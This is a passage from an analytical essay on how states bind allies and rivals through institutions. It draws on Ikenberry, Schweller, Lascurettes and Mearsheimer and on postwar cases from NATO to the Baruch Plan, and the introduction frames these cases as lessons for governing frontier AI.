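# Binding Allies and Binding Rivals in Order-Building, from 1945 to Frontier AI

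## What it means to bind a state

In the study of international relations, binding means tying states, including the leading one, into shared institutions that make it harder to act alone or to leave. The main historical case is the order built after the Second World War. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the Bretton Woods institutions (which dealt with currencies and lending), the United Nations, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and a security treaty with Japan. It accepted some limits on its power in its relations with Western Europe and Japan, but followed a policy of containment toward the Soviet bloc, whose expansion it tried to limit through alliances, deterrence and the denial of resources.

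The United States thus bound its allies and held off its rival, so its experience leaves open whether binding works on rivals. The question now matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some propose a coalition of democracies that would share AI resources and rules and deny key inputs to rivals. Others want an agreement that includes China. Each proposal rests on an assumption about which states can bind one another.

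### The bargain

The American political scientist G. John Ikenberry gave the idea its best-known form in the article *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (winter 1998/99) and, at greater length, in *After Victory* (2001), a book about the settlements that followed the great wars of modern history. He describes a trade that begins when a war ends, between one strong state and several weaker ones.

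Winning a great war gives a state a sudden advantage in power over other states. It can dominate them, using its strength to win each dispute over who gains what. It can abandon them and go home. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into an international order, meaning settled rules and institutions that govern relations among a group of states, though not necessarily all of them.

A state at the height of its strength has two reasons to choose the third course. First, a hegemon (the state with the most power in a system, able to propose the rules others live under) has to win every quarrel afresh if it rules by force. It needs less force where others regard its order as legitimate. Second, rules that a hegemon writes at its peak can go on yielding benefits after the peak has passed. It begins the postwar period "sitting on a declining power base", according to a line from the book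 that Henry Nau quotes in Jervis, Nau and Schweller's exchange *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002). American officials understood their position. George Kennan, who ran policy planning at the State Department, observed in 1948 that the country had about half the world's wealth and 6.3 per cent of its population. Ikenberry quotes his conclusion in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (2001) that the task was to find "a pattern of relationships" that would preserve the disparity.

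Weaker states fear that a hegemon will dominate them if it stays and abandon them to their neighbours if it leaves. In Western Europe after 1945, many governments worried more about abandonment. When Secretary of State George Marshall announced American aid for Europe in June 1947, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, saw the economic help at once, but Sir Oliver Franks later said that Bevin's first thought was that the Americans would not retreat into their own hemisphere as they had after the First World War. Weaker states that expect the hegemon to decline may do better to wait and bargain later, and Ikenberry treats their willingness to sign early as something that needs explaining.

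The trade answers both sides' worries. The leader practises strategic restraint, forgoing some uses of its power now in return for the others' lasting cooperation. It does this through institutions that limit what it can do alone and commit it to stay. The weaker states accept its leadership and give up trying to organise against it. *Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005) divides the American version into two bargains. Under the "realist" bargain, the United States gave its partners military protection and access to its markets and technology, and they gave diplomatic, economic and logistical support in return. Under the "liberal" bargain, they agreed to work within a US-led system, while the United States opened its decisions to them and followed the rules.

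Such a trade depends on other states believing that the leader will restrain itself. The stronger the leader, the more its restraint is worth to them, and the less reason they have to trust a mere promise of it. Ikenberry names two conditions that make this belief easier. The first is a wide gap in power after the war, because the leader then has more to give up and the others have more to fear. The second is democracy, because he argues that agreements between democracies are harder to undo and therefore more reassuring. The first condition is by definition absent between rivals of comparable strength.

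### Lock-in, voice and the cost of leaving

The leader uses institutions to lock in favourable relations, so that they outlast the distribution of power that produced them. The weaker states benefit too, because the same rules limit what the leader can do with its advantage. Ikenberry compares this bargain with constitutional politics inside a country. A party that wins an election holds office for a term and may not use it to ruin the losers for good, which makes it safe for the losers to accept the result. An international order with such limits lowers what he calls the returns to power.

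Voice is the regular chance an institution gives weaker members to influence the leading state's decisions. It comes partly from councils and joint procedures and partly from the leading state's own politics. In *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, Deudney and Ikenberry (1999) stress that American government is decentralised and conducts much of its business in the open. Foreign governments and interest groups can therefore lobby a sympathetic department or committee, and they can usually see policy changes coming. Deudney and Ikenberry suggest that other states would have resisted Japan more in the same role, because outsiders have more trouble influencing Japanese policymaking. Voice is much weaker than a veto, since an ally gets a hearing before the leader acts but may still fail to change the decision.

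An institution must also be hard to leave, or it does little to bind its members. Deudney and Ikenberry point out that NATO's members went beyond a traditional alliance by planning their forces jointly and setting up international commands, partly to make exit difficult. Leaving can also become harder without anyone planning it. Robert Jervis, in his part of the 2002 exchange, describes how officials get used to working through an institution, groups at home come to depend on it, and states neglect the tools they would need to act alone. His example from trade is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments signed to lower tariffs. Lower tariffs increased trade, which raised domestic support for more trade, and governments could then agree to the stronger World Trade Organization.

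This is more plausible for the weaker members than for the leader. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) doubted that institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power, writing that they "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". A strong state can use an institution it controls to bind others, while an institution it does not control is too weak to bind it. He argued instead that America's allies did not organise against it after the Cold War because they shared its values and saw no malign purpose in it, and so had little need of protection from its power.

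Jervis concedes a large part of this. He agrees that no institution will stop the leaders of a major power once they decide that their interests require them to break the rules. He argues that institutions have their effect earlier, by shaping what leaders want and which instruments they have available, but adds that the size and insularity of the United States let it resist much of that influence too. Ikenberry likewise grants in *After Victory* that the United States tried to lock others in while leaving itself as free as it could, and Ikenberry (2019) writes of the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the order that the country had built. Binding therefore gives a state more to lose by acting alone but does not make acting alone impossible, and the strongest member has the least to lose. Anyone who claims that an institution has bound a great power should say what that power would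 lose by leaving.

### Promises, threats, caps and pools

That question, what a state would lose by changing its mind, also helps to separate binding from four things that people confuse with it.

A government that breaks a promise loses mainly its reputation. After the Napoleonic wars, the European powers considered a general guarantee of one another's security. Ikenberry argues that the proposal failed chiefly because these mostly undemocratic governments could not make commitments that would hold. Tsar Alexander I of Russia, for example, ran such a personal foreign policy that nobody could be sure it would stay the same when his mood changed.

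Deterrence works by threat. One state refrains from attacking another because it expects to be hurt badly in return. This can keep the peace for decades, even if the two states share no institution and have agreed on nothing. The standard example is nuclear deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each could destroy the other, so war between them became, as Ikenberry puts it, "utterly irrational", but deterrence gave neither side any say in the other's decisions.

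Reciprocal limits are agreed caps or bans on particular weapons or activities that leave each side otherwise free. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union capped their defences against long-range missiles, but they kept competing in most other respects. A state that quits such an agreement loses the other side's restraint on that one matter. Because this loss may be heavy, reciprocal limits come closer to binding a state than promises or threats do. However, they usually lack breadth and a standing procedure through which each side can influence what the other does next.

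Pooling means developing or holding a technology, or a whole industry, jointly so that no member controls it alone. Through the European Coal and Steel Community, France, West Germany and four neighbours put the heavy industries needed to make war under a common authority. Pooling can bind its members tightly, since a state that leaves may have to rebuild alone what it used to share. But pooling concerns who holds a particular asset, so a loosely run pool may bind nobody, and states can bind one another through trade rules or a joint military command without pooling anything.

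### Three kinds of partner

The theory of binding applies to dangerous partners as well as friends. Deudney and Ikenberry, who call the mutual form "co-binding", describe it as a way for states to tie down potential threats so that they need not arm against them. *After Victory* quotes Jervis on the statesmen of 1815, who came to think that they could best contain menacing states "by keeping close ties on them". How far the theory applies depends on the kind of partner, and discussions of 1945 tend to conflate three kinds.

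An ally, such as Britain in 1945, shares a security commitment with the leading state and does not prepare for war against it. An ally may resent the leader, compete with it in trade and fear its whims, but it wants the leader to stay, so it has a reason to accept the bargain.

A defeated enemy under occupation is in a different position, because it has lost a war to the leading state and given up control of its territory and armed forces. By 1945 Germany and Japan had both surrendered and were governed by foreign troops, and the victors disarmed them before deciding what part they should play in the new order. Ikenberry notes that even when West Germany recovered its sovereignty and an army in the 1950s, it did so under agreements that limited both and placed its forces inside NATO. Both countries later became full allies and their governments came to value the arrangement, but they did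 not have the power to refuse it when they entered.

A peer rival competes with the leading state for security and influence and is strong enough to resist it. It is neither defeated nor occupied, and it can stay outside any institution it dislikes. The Soviet Union was a peer rival after 1945. It had helped win the war, and its army stood in the middle of Europe. American planners could only make offers to the Soviet government, whereas they could redesign the economy of occupied Japan.

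Binding can turn enemies into friends, as the often-cited success of Germany and Japan shows, but both countries had first been completely defeated and occupied. Anyone applying the lesson to a peer rival would have to show that defeat and occupation were incidental to the result, which is hard to do when they came before every other step.

### Two settlements and four views

As the historian Alex Roland points out in his review of *After Victory*, the United States built two orders after 1945. One dealt with the communist bloc through traditional military, economic and political power. The other joined the United States, Western Europe and Japan in an open economic order whose members would settle conflicts by rules and procedures. American planners began work on the Western order during the war, with the closed trading blocs of the 1930s in mind, and containment came later. By the end of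 the 1940s the two orders supported each other, because the Western partnerships helped the United States wage the Cold War, which in turn made Americans willing to pay for them. Ikenberry holds that the Western order had a logic of its own, but he doubts that such an intense formal alliance would have emerged without the Soviet threat. This complicates the case for binding from the start, because its best example developed in the presence of a rival that it excluded.

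Scholars and officials have drawn four conclusions about rivals from this history. The most restrictive is that binding works only with partners whose politics are open and who depend on the leading state for something they cannot easily get elsewhere. A darker conclusion is that leading states build orders to shut rivals out, so they intended to exclude the Soviet Union. Those who take arms control as their model argue that rivals can bind each other on particular matters while competing on the rest. The most hopeful view is that a rival can eventually join an order that allies built without it.

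## The case that binding works only with open and dependent partners

The argument that binding works only with open and dependent partners builds on Ikenberry's two conditions, democracy and a wide gap in power. On this view, weaker states could trust the United States after 1945 because it governed itself openly, and they were willing to make concessions in return for its restraint because it was so much stronger than they were. The Soviet Union had a closed government and a strong army, so it had little to gain from the same bargain.

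### Why openness and a power gap matter

Deudney and Ikenberry argue that American leadership was acceptable to others because the United States lacked a central authority that could make foreign policy on its own. Its decentralised government gave allies a voice in Washington. Some realists, who explain world politics chiefly by power, had faulted the United States for this lack of central authority.

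Binding is also easier when the partners are liberal states, because they already divide power among parliaments, courts and ministries. An institution that limits what a government can do alone is a smaller change for them than for a dictator. Deudney and Ikenberry add that successful co-binding makes further co-binding more likely. States that don't need to arm against one another can do without a powerful, self-contained state apparatus, and governments without one accept the next joint institution more easily.

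A wide gap in power gives both sides a reason to bargain. *Is American Multilateralism in Decline?* (Ikenberry, 2003) argues that every state would like the others to follow rules while it stays free, so each has to decide how much freedom it must give up to get the others to follow the rules. A state will give up more if the others could hurt it by acting without restraint, and if it believes they will keep to the rules. Weak states will therefore concede a lot to a hegemon whose restraint they trust.

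The United States and the Soviet Union had little basis for this exchange. In *Pushing Restraint*, a review of *After Victory*, the British historian J. M. Roberts (2001) points out that American predominance in 1945 could not counter the Red Army's physical control of Eastern Europe. A promise not to dominate is worth less to a state that can defend itself. The American commitment to stay in Europe, which Bevin and his colleagues badly wanted, was a drawback for the Soviet government, which would have been glad to see the Americans go home. Soviet officials could read American newspapers, but they could not expect a congressional committee to take up their cause, and American officials had no comparable view of decisions in the Kremlin.

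The Soviet Union had closed politics, but a peer rival could in principle be a democracy. Ikenberry's calculation also gives a reason to bind rivals. If a state makes its largest concessions to restrain those who could hurt it most, the United States had a stronger motive to bind the Soviet Union than to bind Belgium. But it had no reason to believe Soviet commitments and no suitable concession to offer for them. The case against binding rivals therefore depends heavily on credibility, and it would weaken if rivals could check each other's conduct without relying on open politics.

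Binding can fail even when both conditions hold. The victors of 1919 were mostly democracies, and European leaders wanted an American security commitment, yet the settlement collapsed. Ikenberry blames President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power and missed opportunities, along with conflicts of interest among the allies. Roberts doubts that the power gap was so clear, because demobilisation wiped out American military strength almost overnight.

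In the 2002 exchange between Jervis and colleagues, Henry Nau argued that if Ikenberry's two conditions, the power gap and the type of government, decide whether states can build binding institutions, then those conditions are the main causes of the order and the institutions are secondary. Nau also thought that similarity mattered more than openness, because governments that agree on when a state may legitimately use force have less reason to fear each other. His example is the Holy Alliance of Austria, Prussia and Russia, three conservative monarchies that formed a significant institution for its time even though none of them was open. The Soviet case cannot show which matters more, because the Soviet Union was both closed and unlike the United States.

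Glaser (2019) observes that the idea of a liberal order concerns relations among its members, not their relations with outsiders. Success among allies therefore does not rule out that something else could have worked with a rival.

### Joint plans, a joint command and German arms

The Marshall Plan used Europe's need for dollars to create a joint institution. Marshall said in June 1947 that the European governments should draw up a single programme. Sixteen did so in Paris that summer, after the Soviet Union, which had also received the offer, walked out of the preliminary talks. In 1948 they set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, and American officials asked its members to recommend how to divide the aid. Each government then had to defend its import and investment plans to neighbours who wanted the same dollars. Deudney and Ikenberry see this as a deliberate attempt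 to create economic ties between countries with a history of hostility. Even so, Europe's dependence did not get the Americans the stronger organisation they had hoped for. Britain in particular insisted that governments keep the final say.

NATO's founding treaty of 1949 was rather loose. If someone attacks one member, each of the others must take "such action as it deems necessary", and after the first twenty years any member may leave with one year's notice. Most of the binding came from the organisation the allies built under the treaty after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. They created an integrated command with General Dwight Eisenhower as its first supreme commander, and the United States sent more divisions to Europe. American commanders now had a large say in how Europeans would fight. But American soldiers were also stationed where a Soviet attack would come, so the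 United States could no longer stay out of the start of a European war as it had in 1914 and 1939.

The Soviet threat was much of the reason for all this. According to Deudney and Ikenberry, NATO's most active advocates also wanted to restrain the West European states in their dealings with one another and tie the United States to the continent. They cite the remark by Lord Ismay, NATO's first secretary general, that the alliance's purpose was to keep the Russians out, the Germans down and the Americans in.

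In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's integrated military command and made the allies move their headquarters out of France, though France stayed in the alliance. By then France had its own nuclear weapons, and allied troops in West Germany still stood between it and the Soviet army, so it lost influence over joint planning but little protection. This fits the argument well, since a member that depended less on the command found it easier to leave.

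West Germany depended on its allies for almost everything, including its sovereignty. The United States wanted German troops to help defend Western European countries that had fought Germany only a few years earlier. France proposed a European army that would absorb the German units, but its own parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954. France needed American protection, and the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had warned that failure would force an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy. The threat of losing that protection did not win enough votes for the treaty.

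The governments settled on a substitute that autumn, and it took effect in May 1955. The occupation ended, and West Germany joined NATO and agreed to place its combat forces under NATO command. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It could build long-range missiles, strategic bombers and large warships only with its allies' consent. The Western European Union, made up of West Germany, Italy, Britain, France and the Benelux countries, ran an agency to check that members kept to the arms limits. Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent.

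These terms restrained West Germany far more than anyone else, but they also committed Britain and strengthened the American stake in Europe. They limited West German rearmament but also made it possible. Deudney and Ikenberry argue that West Germany rearmed further than Japan because its allies had bound it more thoroughly and so had less to fear from its army. In his part of the 2002 exchange, Jervis gives NATO much of the credit for keeping West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. The alliance and its Nuclear Planning Group, where members discussed nuclear policy, met many of the country's needs for security and status. He concedes that the policy was essentially American, but doubts that it would have worked without NATO.

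### Allies without a common institution

In Asia the United States dealt with its allies one by one. Japan was still under occupation when it signed the security treaty of September 1951, which gave the United States the right to keep forces in and around the country. The United States could use them to defend Japan but did not promise to do so. It could also use them elsewhere in the Far East and, if the Japanese government asked, against large riots stirred up by a foreign power. Japan could not give bases to any third country without American consent. The treaty would remain in force until both governments agreed that something else had taken its place. The United States did not clearly commit to defending Japan until a revised treaty in 1960, which was accompanied by a promise to consult Japan before certain uses of the bases.

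The political scientist Victor Cha argued in *Powerplay* (2010) that American leaders chose this form because it gave them control. A patron that deals with each ally separately has more control than one whose allies can combine in a council. Cha uses the word "powerplay" for an unequal alliance that a strong state designs to limit what a smaller ally can do. Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek on Taiwan both wanted to reunite their countries by force, and either might have pulled the United States into a war with China. In June 1953, Rhee released some 27,000 prisoners of war to try to wreck the Korean armistice. The United States gave him a defence treaty, but South Korean forces stayed under an American-led command. It gave Chiang a treaty too, with an exchange of notes that required joint agreement before he used force from Taiwan. Cha argues that in Japan, American leaders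 wanted to steer the recovery of a former great power.

Ikenberry attributes the difference between the regions partly to geography. Western Europe had several states of roughly equal size that could join a common pact, while Japan largely stood alone. He also argues in his 2003 article that the United States dominated East Asia but wanted less from it, and so had less reason to give up its freedom of action. In Europe it wanted governments to unite, rebuild and keep communists out of power. It could not force them to do this, so it had to bargain.

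That explanation counts against the view that a wider power gap makes binding easier. The gap was wider in Asia, yet the United States accepted fewer limits there. A leading state seems to bind itself only when it also wants something that only willing partners can provide. In *A World of Our Making*, an essay in the journal *Democracy*, Ikenberry acknowledges that as the American order spread beyond the West, its liberal logic gave way to more traditional domination.

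The Asian alliances also show that dependence is enough to bind the weaker party, while openness matters when the weaker party wants to influence the stronger one. Neither Rhee nor Chiang ran an open government, but the United States restrained both because they needed its protection. Nau notes that the Soviet Union likewise used institutions extensively to hold the Warsaw Pact states together. Japan gained some influence over the United States because its companies lobbied effectively in Washington, above all on trade. Deudney and Ikenberry think this access made American power easier for Japan to accept, even though American firms had no comparable access in Tokyo.

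### Pooling coal and steel

The European Coal and Steel Community went further than NATO, because its members handed some decisions to an authority that none of them controlled. When the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed it in May 1950, he said it would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty in April 1951. It created a High Authority that could tax coal and steel production, fine companies and, under certain conditions, limit output. The treaty ran for fifty years and had no withdrawal clause.

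Defeat and occupation explain much of West Germany's willingness to be bound. The occupying powers already limited its steel production, and an international authority divided up the coal and steel of the Ruhr, its main industrial region. Adenauer was therefore exchanging controls that applied only to Germans for rules that also applied to the French. A German government with full control of the Ruhr would have had much less to gain.

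American backing mattered too. Schuman's circle told the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, about the plan before the announcement and won his support. John McCloy, the American high commissioner in West Germany, then pressed the Ruhr companies to accept the break-up of their cartels, which France wanted before it would sign. Because the United States had troops in Germany and a security commitment to France, the French could accept German recovery with less fear.

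Occupation cannot be the whole explanation, because France and the Benelux countries had been on the winning side and also gave up control over their coal and steel. France feared that German industry would outgrow its own once Allied controls ended, and it wanted secure access to German coal. Britain had also won the war but felt neither worry as strongly, and it declined to join because it would not accept the High Authority's powers in advance. Dependence on a neighbour could thus help persuade a country to give up control, as defeat did in Germany. The pool also bound its members less in practice than on paper. When a coal glut hit in 1959, the High Authority asked the member governments for emergency powers over production and imports, and they refused.

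### The ally that the United States shut out

Nuclear weapons test the case more severely, because the leading state held a technology that its closest ally badly wanted. Britain had an open government and needed American money and protection. It also had an agreement, made at Quebec in August 1943, in which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill set terms for working on the bomb together and promised that neither country would use it against a third party without the other's consent. British scientists went to Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the weapon. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat.

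Both agreements were secret, and few members of Congress knew of them. In the summer of 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which set up a civilian commission to run the American programme and stopped it from sharing information about weapons with any other country, including Britain.

The division of power that gives allies a way to influence American decisions worked against Britain here. Roosevelt could make promises, but he could not commit a legislature that had not seen them. Roberts recalls that British governments exasperated nineteenth-century European statesmen in a similar way, because they could not bind their successors. Democracies may nonetheless keep commitments better than other states, but that is a statistical question that one case cannot settle. Britain's experience with Roosevelt suggests that an open government's commitments are more credible once they have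 gone through its open procedures, as the NATO treaty did when the Senate approved it.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. A year later it gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used nuclear weapons, in return for a limited exchange of information. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 alarmed the American government and made it keener to draw on allied science. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1958, and the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear defence that July. The amended law allowed the closest cooperation on weapons only with allies that had already made substantial progress by themselves, which at the time meant Britain.

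So Britain got almost nothing while it depended on American knowledge, and regained access once it had shown that it could manage without it. A simple version of the argument would predict the reverse. The wider partnership continued during the cutoff, and Britain helped to found NATO in that period. But a state can bind itself to an ally's defence and still refuse to share its most important weapon. Openness and dependence may have been necessary for nuclear sharing, but they did not cause it.

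### Did the institutions restrain the United States?

The British experience supports Schweller, who doubts that institutions seriously limited American power. His standard is whether they made the United States do things it would not otherwise have done. In his reply to Jervis and Nau, he wrote that since the end of the Cold War the United States had rushed to enlarge NATO and had sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and two wars in the Balkans. He asked whether this was the record of "a bound hegemon".

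Some of the examples on the list are weak. The United States fought the Gulf War of 1991 with the authority of the UN Security Council, and enlarging NATO gave it more countries to defend. Iraq became a stronger example the year after Schweller wrote, when the Bush administration invaded despite open opposition from France and Germany. There was also an earlier example in August 1971, when President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports without consulting the allies whose currencies depended on that exchange. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States had opposed the British and French attack on Egypt and forced Britain to stop by withholding financial support while the pound was falling. No ally could put similar pressure on the United States in 1971.

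Ikenberry concedes much of this, writing in the 2003 article that "the actual restraints on U.S. policy were minimal" in the postwar bargain with Europe. Open trade and convertible currencies suited the American economy anyway. The United States kept the right to use force by itself outside Europe, and the major agreements contained vetoes, weighted votes and escape clauses. The American guarantee to Western Europe was the main binding commitment.

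Defenders of binding can reply that partners gained influence, though not a veto. On 30 November 1950, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to seek a firm promise of consultation. Truman was ready to give him one privately, but Truman's advisers objected to putting it in writing, and the public statement recorded only the president's wish to keep the prime minister informed. Attlee was able to put his case directly to Truman, who kept the decision on using the bomb.

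It is hard to say how often such access changed what the United States did. Schweller proposed a way to find out. If institutions gradually reshape what states want, members should break the rules less often over time, even as the hegemon's power declines. If members break the rules more often, the institutions were mostly reflecting the hegemon's power. Neither he nor Jervis ran this test in their exchange, and it would be difficult because someone would first have to decide which departures from the rules count.

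Other things also kept the allies from turning against the United States. Ikenberry himself points to geography, because a power across an ocean threatens its partners less than one next door and can help settle quarrels among them. That advantage would have existed even with weaker institutions. The institutions added regular access to American decisions, which allies who relied on American protection valued. A state able to protect itself against the United States would have asked for much more than Attlee got.

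## The case that orders are built to shut rivals out

The Soviet Union stayed outside most of the institutions that the United States built with its allies. If binding works only with open and dependent partners, this could have happened without anyone planning it. But in *Orders of Exclusion* (2020), the American political scientist Kyle Lascurettes argues that such exclusion is usually deliberate, and that leading states write the basic rules of an order to weaken or keep out whoever threatens them.

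### Rules aimed at a threat

Lascurettes studied nine occasions between 1648 and 1989 when a great war or similar upheaval gave leading states the chance to change the rules. He found that they mostly did so when they saw a major new threat to their security or their primacy. According to Manangan's review of *Orders of Exclusion* (2021), the kind of threat affects the rules they choose. Against a rival that is dangerous only because of its army, a leading state wants new rules of behaviour, such as a ban on conquest. If the rival also spreads a hostile ideology, the leading state also writes membership rules that exclude the rival's form of government. If it sees no new threat, it leaves the rules alone.

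Such rules can hurt a rival that never accepts them, because they affect how other states treat it. In 1648, for example, France and Sweden pushed for a system of sovereign states. According to Benjamin Duerr's book review in *Global Policy*, Lascurettes explains that this undercut their two main enemies, the Catholic Church and the Habsburg Empire, which both claimed authority over states. Lascurettes also argues that Woodrow Wilson wanted democracy and orderly government as conditions for joining the League of Nations because Bolshevik Russia met neither.

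He compared exclusion with three other motives. A leading state might want to bind weaker states (Ikenberry's view), to spread its own beliefs, or to avoid repeating a past disaster. Exclusion explained the nine cases best, and learning from disasters came second.

John Mearsheimer, another American political scientist, focuses less on motives than on what institutions do during a rivalry. *Bound to Fail* (Mearsheimer, 2019) distinguishes bounded orders from international orders. A bounded order has a limited membership, usually under one great power, and helps its members compete with a rival. An international order, in Mearsheimer's usage, must include all the great powers, and it does little when they are rivals because its members agree on little. On this view, the United States and the Soviet Union each ran a bounded order during the Cold War and shared a thin international one. Mearsheimer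 expects the United States and China to end up with a similar arrangement.

Mearsheimer's argument works even if nobody set out to exclude anyone, but Lascurettes needs evidence of intent, so it matters when American officials began to see the Soviet Union as a threat. In an H-Diplo roundtable on Lascurettes's book (Shifrinson, Ashford and colleagues, 2021, *Roundtable XII-12*), Emma Ashford calls this attention to timing a strength and writes that it helps to explain why some postwar institutions were global in ambition and others were not. If Lascurettes is right, the institutions that Americans designed while they still saw the Soviet Union as a partner should have had room for it, and the later ones should not.

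### A seat and a veto

In October 1943 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China declared in Moscow that they would set up a general international organisation. Roosevelt wanted these four powers to police the postwar world together. American, British and Soviet officials worked out much of the organisation's design in Washington in 1944, but they could not agree on voting in the Security Council. The Soviet delegation, under Andrei Gromyko, wanted each great power to be able to block any decision, even on a dispute involving that power.

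Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled most of this at Yalta in February 1945. A permanent member could veto the use of force or sanctions, even against itself, but it had to abstain when the Council recommended a peaceful settlement of its own dispute. At the San Francisco conference on the UN Charter that spring, Soviet delegates tried to extend the veto to discussion. Stalin gave this up in June after Truman's envoy, Harry Hopkins, raised it with him in Moscow.

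The Soviet Union helped write the terms of the United Nations and joined as a founder. The American government wanted a veto too, partly because it doubted that the Senate would accept the Charter without one. These vetoes meant that the Security Council could not act against either country, which fits Mearsheimer's description of an order that includes every great power and does little.

In the roundtable, Lascurettes concedes that Roosevelt had an inclusive order in mind but says that his successors abandoned it. He still considers the wartime plans exclusionary because, as Duerr recounts in Global Policy, he argues that American planners chose principles such as open economies and individual rights that fascist states could not meet, and chose them for that reason. But the fascist states were losing the war by then. Ikenberry answers in the roundtable that the planners' overwhelming goal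 was to prevent another Great Depression and another collapse of democracy. Either motive would have produced much the same plans, so the plans are weak evidence for either one.

### Absent from Bretton Woods

A Soviet delegation attended the Bretton Woods conference in July 1944, where forty-four governments designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Harry Dexter White, the chief American negotiator, wanted the Soviet Union to join. The conference gave it the third-largest quota in the Fund, $1.2 billion, after those of the United States and Britain. Quotas determined how much a member paid in, how many votes it had and how much it could borrow. One clause also let a member change its exchange rate without permission if this did not affect other members' transactions, which suited the Soviet Union because its government controlled all foreign trade.

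The Soviet government let the deadline of 31 December 1945 pass without ratifying the Bretton Woods agreements. Membership would have meant paying part of its quota in gold and reporting its gold reserves and national income, which it kept secret. Some Soviet officials favoured joining anyway to get loans. But the government had asked the United States for a large reconstruction loan in January 1945 and had not received one, and at the end of the year the foreign ministry advised that joining without the loan might look like weakness.

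In this case the Soviet Union excluded itself. The Americans had adjusted the rules to attract it, which is hard to explain if they wanted it out. But the Fund mainly helped countries that traded through markets and worried about their exchange rates, so a planned economy had less to gain from joining. A leading state can unintentionally deter a rival by designing institutions around economies like its own.

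### An offer to share the bomb

The Fund could leave the Soviet economy largely alone, but atomic control required access to a country's mines, laboratories and factories, because no one could otherwise be sure that its government was not building bombs. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the next month.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the American plan through its successive drafts. The State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, then the department's second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. They relied on consultants who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 assumed that inspection alone would not work. The same material could go into a power station or a bomb,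 so if states ran their own plants, inspectors would have to guess what they meant to do with it. The report therefore proposed an international authority that would own the mines, refineries and reactors. A state running such a plant on its own would then be evidence of a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no side would be left with nothing if the system broke down.

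Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to earlier presidents, to present the American position. Baruch kept the authority but changed the terms, partly to leave more room for private industry. In his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946 (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he called punishment "the very heart of our present security system". The treaty would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material without permission, seizing one of the authority's plants or obstructing its staff. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch wanted punishment to be fast because he thought a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal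 had recommended.

Gromyko replied five days later with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. The three plans differed most on who would hold the technology and when the United States would give up its bombs.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of dangerous plants | The authority owns them, along with all mines and refineries | The authority owns or manages them; private firms can mine and refine | States keep them but may not make weapons |
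| Checks | Ownership, plus inspection of peaceful work | Ownership, licences and free access for inspectors | A committee under the Security Council |
| Punishment | No automatic penalties | Fixed penalties that no veto can stop | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws; the veto remains |
| End of American bombs | In phases, once the authority exists | After the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

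### Who had to go first

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would explain its proposals during the talks and release more information once the treaty was in force. The plan's international authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including deposits in the Soviet Union, and take over dangerous plants in stages. Once the controls and penalties were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over what it knew about producing atomic energy. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States would guarantee to eliminate its stockpile only when the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

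The early steps required much less of the Americans than of the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could pull out partway through, having given up little. By then, the Soviet Union would have revealed where its uranium was and foreign inspectors would have seen much of its industry, while the United States would still be the only country with atomic bombs. Even if everything went to plan, American scientists would still know how to build a bomb, which Soviet scientists would never have done.

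The United States also had a reason for its position. It was demobilising fast, and according to a history of the bomb project by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, American officials saw the Soviet army as a threat to Europe. If the United States had destroyed its bombs within three months, as Gromyko proposed, it would have given up its main counterweight to that army before anyone had inspected a Soviet plant.

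Baruch treated the clause removing the veto as essential, although it probably made little practical difference. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported after the speech that some delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". The clause mattered more to the Soviet government, which expected to lose almost any vote in a UN body. Eight months after the Charter took effect, the Americans were asking it to give up the veto, its main protection in the UN.

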